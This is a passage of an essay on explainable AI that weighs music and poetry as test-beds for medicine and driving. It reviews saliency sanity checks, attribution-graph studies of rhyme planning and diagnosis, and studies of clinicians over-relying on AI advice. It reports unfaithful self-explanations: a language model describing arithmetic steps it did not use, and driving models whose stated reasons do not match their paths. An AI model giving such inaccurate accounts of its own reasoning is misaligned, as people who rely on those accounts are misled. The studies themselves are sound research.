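In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, objected to an arrangement of this sort. In an open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were providing unpaid testing and feedback for a company worth $150 billion, and that OpenAI was using them to make Sora look friendly to artists. They also put a tool online that let anyone use Sora through their access. OpenAI suspended the early-access programme within hours and said that taking part was voluntary. The artists wrote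 that they objected to the terms, not to AI as a tool for art. Researchers can offer better terms by paying participants and letting them publish what they find, including criticism.

Consent is also a problem for training data. The melody generator's Irish tunes came from a community website, and some of the data included contributors' names. Traditional tunes are mostly out of copyright, but people who post them for other musicians to play have not necessarily agreed to their use in training an AI. Newer work also raises copyright issues. Visual artists sued several makers of image generators in 2023, and the major record labels sued the makers of the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024, both over training on their work without permission.

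Bryan-Kinns and colleagues reply that explainability can be part of the remedy. They think designing explainable systems with artists will help keep the artist central to the creative process. At the first workshop, the artist Makayla Lewis called for generative models to be open about attribution, and Bryan-Kinns suggests that explainable AI could show whose work a model used to produce something new. The manifesto demands consent for the use of data and more control for artists over machine-learning systems. It also warns that badly designed explanations could make AI harder to use and push it further towards productivity and efficiency.

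The reply is stronger for some kinds of control than for others. A labelled slider gives a musician more control over what a model produces, but not over the data it was trained on. A reliable record of whose work contributed to a song would be more valuable, because a composer could use it to ask for payment. The melody generator provides no such record; its map of the training data does not name the people who contributed the tunes.

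## Can an explanation be checked where there is no right answer?

When a classifier labels a violin as a cello, engineers know the correct label and can look for the cause of the mistake. Bryan-Kinns points out that the arts have "no correct set of outputs" to compare with. One objection to the test-bed claim is therefore that if nobody can say what a music generator should have played, it seems nobody could show that an explanation of its playing is right.

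The objection confuses a model's output with the explanation of that output. An explanation is correct if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, even when the output is a tune, which can't be right or wrong in the way a diagnosis can. Researchers can therefore check the explanation by examining the model, even if people disagree about whether the tune is good.

Suppose a program scores how jaunty a bar of music is:

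score = 3 × number of notes + 1 × range in semitones

A bar with 8 notes and a range of 5 semitones scores 29. Adding one note raises the score to 32, while adding one semitone of range raises it only to 30. An explanation that says an extra semitone matters more to the program than an extra note is therefore false, and researchers can show this without deciding whether the bar is jaunty. They can also test an explanation method by altering the program. If they change the weight on notes from 3 to 0, the number of notes no longer affects the score, so a method that still credits the notes is wrong about the altered program.

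The work is much harder with a neural network, which has millions of such numbers and no labels on them, but the logic is the same. Researchers use the explanation to predict what a change inside the model will do, then make the change and see whether the output matches the prediction.

The prediction has to be specific enough to fail, and some kinds of art are better for this than others. People could disagree about whether a tune has become sadder, but a program can look up two words in a pronouncing dictionary to see whether they rhyme, count the beats in a line, or test whether every note belongs to a given key. Pati and Lerch similarly checked whether generated melodies stayed within the scales in their dataset. Such checks are imperfect, since dictionaries have gaps and some rhymes are loose, like "craze" and "page", but they are far easier than deciding whether a poem is good.

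### Heat maps that ignored the model

Some popular ways of making heat maps failed a test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018). Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold everything it has learned, so a heat map that describes the network should change when the weights do. They replaced trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after.

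*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes a second test from the same work. It compares the maps of a network trained on correct labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a dog might be labelled "teapot". The review reports that two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, had done well on other measures but produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data.

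Such maps can fool people because they look sensible. An edge detector has no information about dogs, yet it will trace a dog's outline, and a viewer may take that outline as evidence that the network was responding to the dog. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats this warning and applies the weight test to a new image classifier, so the test is still in use.

Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that used the model's weights to scatter dots over the picture would produce a completely different map once the weights were randomised, so it would pass the test even though neither map explained anything.

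Later work also complicated the original verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods, many of them based on gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity to each pixel. All the methods that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. It used pictures that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation and the plain version of the same method both passed on these pictures. The paper concluded that these checks gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

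A method that fails on one set of pictures may therefore pass on another, even when both sets are harmless and fairly simple. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a heat map on paintings and then use it on X-rays.

Whether an explanation is faithful to the model is about as hard to check in medicine as in the arts. A radiologist can outline a tumour, and researchers can measure how much of the heat map falls inside the outline, which they can't do for a painting. But this measures whether the map points at the disease, not whether it describes the model. If a classifier relies on a hospital's marker, a faithful map would miss the tumour completely. Researchers therefore can't tell from the outline alone whether a low score comes from a bad map or a bad model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges that nobody generally knows what the "correct" map would be.

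### A rhyme and a diagnosis

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to a poem and a medical case. The study looked for the intermediate steps between a prompt and a response in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

A single neuron in such a model often has several unrelated functions, so examining neurons one by one is not very informative. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for most of the model, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something people can name, such as a word, a place or a disease. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature promotes another. They removed the minor features and grouped similar ones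 by hand.

The substitute reproduces the real model only approximately, so they treated each graph as a hypothesis. They tested it by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the real model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They finalized the groups and labels before measuring the effects.

The poem was a rhyming couplet. Its first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and then looking for a rhyme.

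When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line ended in "green". The change worked only at the line break, not at the other positions they tried in the prompt. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

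The medical prompt described a woman of 32 who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The task was to name one other symptom to ask about. The model's top answer was visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active. Pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in the rival conditions.

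| Test | Rhyme | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the main features | Line changes to end in "habit" | Question changes to decreased appetite |
| Insert features from elsewhere | Line ends in the inserted word in 70% of cases | None reported |
| Make the change at other positions | No effect away from the line break | None reported |
| Cases tested by intervention | One couplet in detail, plus 25 poems | One patient |

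The poem was tested more thoroughly than the diagnosis, although the diagnosis matters more. This may be partly because a poem is easier to test. Anyone can see whether a line ends in "green", but it takes medical knowledge to say which disease a question about appetite belongs to.

Neither experiment depended on the quality of the output. The poem test would have worked equally well on a bad couplet. The diagnosis test shows that a representation of preeclampsia influenced the model's question, but not that the model chose the best question. In another medical example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model was given the case of a man with signs of heart failure and suggested asking about chest pain. This was an excellent question, but they could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other.

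"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The method found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The procedure guarantees some agreement between the graphs and the interventions, so the paper puts most weight on changes in the final output. It calls the diagnosis a "single, brief case study" with textbook symptoms, and says that it does not justify relying on a model's medical answers without a human expert.

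*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes that the graph can justify only "local" trust, meaning trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case. If the model had merely repeated medical texts, the arrows in the graph should have run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances", but they passed through the disease.

### Other models, same couplets

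Several papers in 2026 tested whether other language models plan their rhymes. They disagree, and the reasons are instructive.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They used a much simpler method than Anthropic's. To move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged its internal activity over many first lines of each type and added the difference between the two averages while it read a new line. This worked across the models and changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They concluded that planning is universal in such models from 1 billion parameters upwards.

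*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if an internal representation both causes a later word and shapes the earlier words so that the later one fits. The simplest example is a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an" before "accountant", a model must represent the noun one word early. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model, did this well.

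Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger Qwen-3 models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the models normally rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the line a steered model wrote made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original line did. The models seemed to write most of the second line without much planning, then take the rhyming sound from the first line.

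Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the information a model contains from the information it uses. They trained a simple program to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and its predictions were good, especially for larger models. Then they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This shifted the rhyme in up to 63% of samples from Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, but had almost no effect on any other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

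This helps to explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues chose whichever position worked best for each model, which in most models was the last word of the first line, according to Ma and Rui. Changing the activity there may do little more than make the model treat that line as if it ended in another word. Ma and Rui's distinction matches the gap between reading and control that Pati and Lerch found in music generators.

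*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most direct attempt to extend Anthropic's result, using feature-based tools on four small open models. As in the original, inserting a rhyme feature worked at only one position, but here it was the last position before the rhyme, where the model was about to write the word anyway. When Jacopin inserted the feature at the line break, the inserted word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when Jacopin left it alone.

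Jacopin does not regard this as a refutation. The models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the available tools found features for writing a word, which may differ from those for planning one. The original study also did not report how strongly it boosted or suppressed features.

Rhyme is a good test-bed for finding out whether an explanation method works and how it can mislead, because a pronouncing dictionary can score thousands of lines quickly. Jacopin's experiments on whole lines produced 8,640 of them, and nobody could check that many suggested medical questions as easily. But the finding about couplets did not carry over reliably from one language model to another on the same task, so it would be rash to assume that it carries over from poetry to medicine, even within one model.

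### What counts as knowing a feature's name

The features in Anthropic's study are related to those produced by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of features, nearly all inactive at any given moment. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents, and the ways they can check their interpretation vary from field to field.

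Explanations of audio models can be checked unusually firmly because software can measure pitch and loudness from a recording. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the internal codes of three audio models. They then fitted simple formulas linking the resulting features to pitch, loudness and timbre, and used them to follow how these properties develop as a music generator builds up a piece. If a feature were wrongly labelled as pitch or loudness, comparing it with the measurements should soon reveal the error.

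Other musical features have no such standard to be checked against. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) found well-known musical concepts in a generator, along with regularities that need further investigation. A composer may welcome a pattern that music theory has no name for. In a model that reads medical scans, an unnamed pattern could be an unknown sign of disease or a quirk of the scanner, and someone would have to find out which before relying on it. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) adds that studies of this kind have looked at features one at a time and missed the relations between them.

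The evidence for the "preeclampsia" label is weaker than the evidence for a pitch label. Lindsey and colleagues chose the label by reading passages of text that activate the features, then tested it by suppressing those features. The suppression test is stronger evidence than the reading, because a feature can respond to a word without affecting the answer. But the label could still be wrong, since suppressing a feature that represented "serious complication of pregnancy" might have changed the question in the same way.

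Labelling by hand is slow, so *ADAG* (2026) automates it by grouping features according to what activates them and what they promote. A language model then describes each group and checks the description, which means that the explanation of one model depends on the reliability of another.

### Stated reasons in driving

Models can also explain their answers in words, but these explanations may be false even when the answers are right. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how, it described carrying the one. But the graph showed that one path had estimated the sum while another had worked out its last digit.

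Some driving models now routinely generate such reasons. They take in camera images, describe the scene, state what the car should do and produce a path for it to follow. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some designs derive the reasons and the path from the same visual information, without making the path depend on the reasons. The reasons may then be a rationalisation, though a passenger would naturally assume that they determine the path.

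Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 recorded scenes and varied what each model received. A model that wrote out its reasons scored 92.56 on a standard planning test, and one that wrote none scored 92.58. A model with neither reasons nor camera images scored 92.92. The scores depended instead on a short text giving the car's speed, recent movements and route. Without it, the score of a model that wrote reasons fell to 54.56.

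They also replaced the decision in the model's written reasons with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score only fell from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement. In every sample they inspected, the written reasons correctly supported one direction, but the path went the other way.

Song and colleagues had trained these models themselves, and an overall score can hide changes in individual paths. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took four existing models, edited the reasons each had written and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording might disturb a model, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They also blanked out the cameras for comparison. The table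 gives the average movement for the three models they tested on the same 349 driving events. The last column counts how often the path ended on the side, left or right, that the unedited text had named.

| Model | Reasons deleted | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked | Path matches stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
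| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text is usually a good guide to where the car will go. But giving the model a different decision changed the path less than removing the text did, so the text probably describes a path that other information has largely determined. Alpamayo-1.5's path depends more on the content of its text, but that text gives the correct side less than half the time.

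Both results for Alpamayo-1.5 should be read with some caution. Blanking the cameras is a drastic intervention. A shift of 0.64 metres is also not negligible, because a car may need to move less than a metre to pass a parked truck. Finally, Manalu and colleagues judged whether the car went left or right by where its path ended, but a car that nudges right on a road that bends left may still end up on the left.

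In another experiment they erased from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. They prepared 425 such cases across the three models. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new paths did not always match them.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models understand which things in a scene affect the car. At a green light, for example, the light is the reason to proceed, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car may be irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at adjusting the path when the scene changed, so a good answer doesn't guarantee a good path. With so few models, though, only a strong relationship between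 the two would have shown up.

Researchers are trying to train models so that their stated reasons agree with the paths they choose. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first had a person compare 200 pairs of responses from two versions of Alpamayo, before and after training that rewarded good driving. The paths often improved even where the reasons did not. They then trained a critic to check that each step, from the scene to the reasons to the path, was consistent with the one before, and rewarded a model for passing. The resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially altered scenes as a leading existing model. They show that a faithful model must pass these checks, but that passing does not prove a model is faithful, because it might write a consistent account and still compute the path in some other way.

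*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training data, both the path and the reasons for it, from a rule-based planner whose internal record lists the constraints and safety checks that produced the path. The reasons are therefore true of the planner, but a network that learns to imitate both could still produce the path and the reasons separately. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tests a system in which a language model reports facts about the scene, which become explicit constraints on the planner. This makes it easier to measure what the stated facts contribute.

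Written medical reasoning has a related weakness. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) turned models' written diagnostic reasoning into diagrams of symptoms, diagnoses and the links between them. It found no evidence that the models reasoned consistently about clinically similar cases, although their diagnoses were good. Inconsistent reasoning can still be faithful, but a doctor who has seen how a model reasoned about one patient could not count on it to reason the same way about a similar patient.

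The driving researchers did all this with recordings and simulations, so nobody was in danger. This weakens one argument for starting in the arts, because testing faithfulness on old scans or recorded drives is as harmless as testing it on songs. The arts can still offer output that is easy to check, such as rhyme, but a driving path measured in metres is just as easy to score.

### When a true explanation does harm

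In the arts, an explanation can be faithful and still unwelcome. At the first XAIxArts workshop, Arora and Sarkar argued that explanation could devalue a work. In Bryan-Kinns's account of their argument, the audience's effort to make sense of a piece is part of its value, so a thorough explanation may reduce its meaning. A work would also lose something if people could no longer appreciate it without the explanation.

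No clinician would say that explaining a diagnosis of preeclampsia makes it mean less. An explanation can reduce confidence in a diagnosis, for instance by revealing that the model relied on a hospital's marker, but then it has served its purpose by exposing a fault. An explanation can diminish an artwork without revealing any fault. Some readers of the couplet, for example, might enjoy "rabbit" less after learning that the word was in place before the line began.

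This affects studies that ask people which explanation they prefer, but not tests of faithfulness, since the "rabbit" features do the same thing whether or not anyone wants to know about them. Nicola Privato and Jack Armitage argued at the same workshop that no single explanation suits everyone, because each is relative to an audience. Artists might reasonably choose one that leaves part of the process mysterious. If a research team used their preferences to decide which methods to develop further, it could discard the method a doctor would need.

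## Do people use explanations in the same way when lives are at stake?

Someone using the melody generator can make a hundred variations in an evening, keep three and learn from the rest. A wrong guess about what a control does wastes a few seconds, and the unexpected result may be the best of the session. Some musicians build the explanation themselves. Bryan-Kinns describes a project by Gabriel Vigliensoni and Rebecca Fiebrink in which the musician has to map an audio model's latent space onto something playable before steering through it live. Making this map, which explains the model, is part of composing.

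A clinician usually gets one recommendation about one patient and has to accept or reject it. A driver taking over from an automated car has only seconds to react. A passenger can do little with an explanation except feel more or less safe. All three might see the same kind of explanation, such as a picture or a sentence, but they need it for different things, so a method that suits one may fail another.

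### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Many studies of explanations replace the real task with a simpler one, called a proxy task. Often they show people an explanation and ask them to predict what the AI will decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the results of such a task still hold when people have to make the decision themselves.

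The participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four plates that it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Some of the explanations revealed the AI's mistakes. In one case, the similar plates suggested that it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

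In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation and 18 had no help from the AI.

| Task and measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
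| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Deciding: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferred explanation depended on the task. Those who predicted the AI's verdict preferred the similar plates, while those who made the decision preferred the ingredient lists, even though the plates helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes. A designer who followed the second group's preference would have kept the ingredient lists, with which people were wrong on more than half of those mistakes. The prediction task also would not have helped the designer choose, because people predicted equally accurately with both versions.

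People who had no AI were 46% accurate. Explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% with a recommendation alone to 74%, but anyone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the food would have scored 75%.

Buçinca and colleagues think the cause is mental effort. People can't predict the AI's verdict without studying the explanation, so they prefer one that is easy to study. When they make the decision themselves, they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer, and a list that looks demanding may make the AI seem competent. A third study gives this some support. Of 11 people who did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, like the people in the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. The group was very small, but the team repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

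This is one task with two kinds of explanation, so it shows that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often. It still weakens some of the evidence for transfer. The experiment by Lage and colleagues gave similar results in its alien-meal and alien-medicine versions, but it also asked people to work out what an AI would recommend. The two versions might have differed more if people had been free to ignore the rules.

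This also matters for studies that ask artists how understandable a system feels. Most of what is known about the melody generator in use comes from musicians' own accounts, and a composer who records each reaction to a tool probably pays it even more attention than someone thinking aloud. Such accounts may overstate how closely an ordinary user would study the controls. This is a minor problem in music, because there is hardly any other measure of a tool's success than whether musicians enjoy it and like what they make with it. A clinic can also measure the share of correct diagnoses, and the meal experiment suggests that opinions predict it poorly.

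### Does having more to lose make people more careful?

Doctors take mental shortcuts even when the stakes are high, so we can't assume they check explanations more closely than musicians do. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys that put the rate of diagnostic error in medicine at about 10–15% and attribute three quarters of the errors to faulty thinking. Experiments that vary the stakes directly have given conflicting results.

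Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain by being right. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze as an explanation made no clear difference to over-reliance in easy and medium mazes, but reduced it in the hardest ones, which took a lot of work to solve alone. Writing the route out in words ("left, left, up") was no better than giving no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue wherever the route had gone through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

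In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. So both a better explanation and a bigger reward made people more careful.

Explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, though, because anyone can see when a route crosses a wall. A heat map on an X-ray can't be checked this way, because a model can highlight the right part of the lung and still give the wrong diagnosis.

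Money helped less when people could not easily check the advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In an experiment with 843 people, those without AI declined 32% of the questions, and those with access to it declined 2%.

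Other participants in that experiment earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They declined to answer 41% of the questions without AI and 8% with it. With this incentive, those who had access to the AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. People with the same money at stake and no AI got 27% right. In another of the experiments, access to the wrong advice raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76 when no money was at stake.

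In a third study, higher stakes seem to have made over-reliance worse. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in creatures made of eight blocks. They judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. Some participants read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, while the others read that it was life-threatening and that the bonus was £4.50.

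The high-stakes group took longer over each decision with the AI, but were no more accurate and accepted more of its wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to their own judgement when they were right and the AI was wrong. There was no such link in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people who feel uncertain and under pressure may let the AI take the responsibility.

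This result calls for caution. Both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the story about a deadly disease may not have had much effect. The high-stakes bonus also required 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the low-stakes one, and the harder target could have caused the pressure. Neither Johnson nor Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants explanations.

The three sets of results are compatible if extra care helps only when it can uncover the mistake. Someone solving a maze can trace the route, and someone taking a film quiz can at least distrust the AI and leave the question blank. Someone looking at an ambiguous picture of blocks may learn nothing new by thinking for longer. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

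Uncertainty about whether higher stakes make people rely on the AI more or less is enough to weaken the test-bed argument. The formula for adjusting a result to a new mix of users assumes that each kind of user behaves the same way in both settings. If higher stakes can push people either way, a study of relaxed musicians can't show which will happen in a hospital. These experiments can't show it either, since their participants risked only a few cents or pounds.

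### What clinicians do with explanations

The largest of these experiments with clinicians tested explanations where they ought to be most valuable. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They judged two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations of the AI's output.

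Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| AI model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps undid about a fifth of the harm done by the biased models, though this may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps might have slightly added to the harm or undone more than half of it, but they probably did not undo all of it.

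The bias was visible in the maps. One model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a map from this model that highlights the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Like a faithful map of the model that relied on a hospital's marker, this map highlighted the wrong place, and people either didn't notice or didn't know what to conclude. Jabbour comments that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

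The form of the explanation matters too. A study in 2022 had 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right about six and wrong about two. Some saw a box drawn around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, with no clear difference.

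The boxes also led physicians to agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from greater compliance, which helps only if the AI is usually right. The physicians did not rate either kind of explanation as clearly more useful, so their ratings alone would not have shown the difference. Because everyone saw some explanation, the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

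More recent AI systems can explain a diagnosis in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old.

| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
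|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. The clearest effect of the step-by-step reasoning was that radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians notice the AI's errors, and it seems to when compared with a list of five diagnoses. But radiologists who got only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who got the reasoning, and the figure for the reasoning comes from only four cases.

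The radiologists with step-by-step reasoning also had better advice. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the team looked only at cases where all three versions of the advice were equally right or wrong. Participants found all three similarly helpful, so their impressions again didn't show which format worked. The reasoning could also have helped these radiologists without being faithful, a problem Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge.

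Reviews of the field have also found mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identifies 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or on medical concepts did better on both measures. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

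Greater trust is a doubtful goal, because a hospital would want clinicians to trust an AI less when its advice is wrong. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a review of 13 studies, reports that explanations were associated with more trust in four of seven imaging studies. But some of the reviewed studies found that trust fell when the AI explained wrong advice.

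*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* is a study of AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. Radiologists' comments in the study suggest why errors go undetected. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions but not the logic that led from the lesions to the stage. They most trusted the kind that followed clinical reasoning most closely, but it also took more mental effort.

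Many medical tools have no evidence on how clinicians use explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI for scans done where the patient is being treated. Fifteen didn't mention explanations, and none tested whether clinicians understood them or changed a decision because of them. So there would often be no clinical result to compare with a promising result from music.

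Nobody's life depended on the answers in these experiments either, since the clinicians were judging written cases and stored images. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* came closer to the real situation. Physicians in a simulated intensive care unit examined a mannequin standing in for patients with sepsis, while an experimenter playing the nurse asked them what to prescribe. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases with explanations that the researchers had secretly scrambled. Researchers can therefore test false explanations on clinicians as well as musicians.

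### Drivers and passengers

None of these experiments took place in a car, but some are relevant to explanations for drivers. In the mazes, people did not benefit from a route written in words, even though they faced no emergency. A driver with two seconds to take the wheel is even less likely to check a sentence about why the car is braking. A symbol marking the hazard would be more like the highlighted route, because the driver could compare it with the road at a glance.

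Drivers also don't usually ask for the message. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI's advice appeared automatically. Without money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they had no AI. Displaying an answer was enough to stop them from admitting that they didn't know. If drivers react the same way, a confident message on the dashboard could discourage them from looking for themselves, though answering a film quiz is very different from watching a road.

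Passengers in a driverless car are in a different position, since they can't correct a mistake even if they spot it. It is reasonable to measure their comfort, much as one might measure a musician's enjoyment, but comfort isn't evidence that an explanation is true. A passenger could be soothed by the explanations from Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model, even though its words often failed to match its path.

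### Which lessons from the arts might carry over?

Work on explanation in the arts has also produced design advice, which doesn't depend on musicians and doctors behaving alike. Three pieces of this advice have some support elsewhere.

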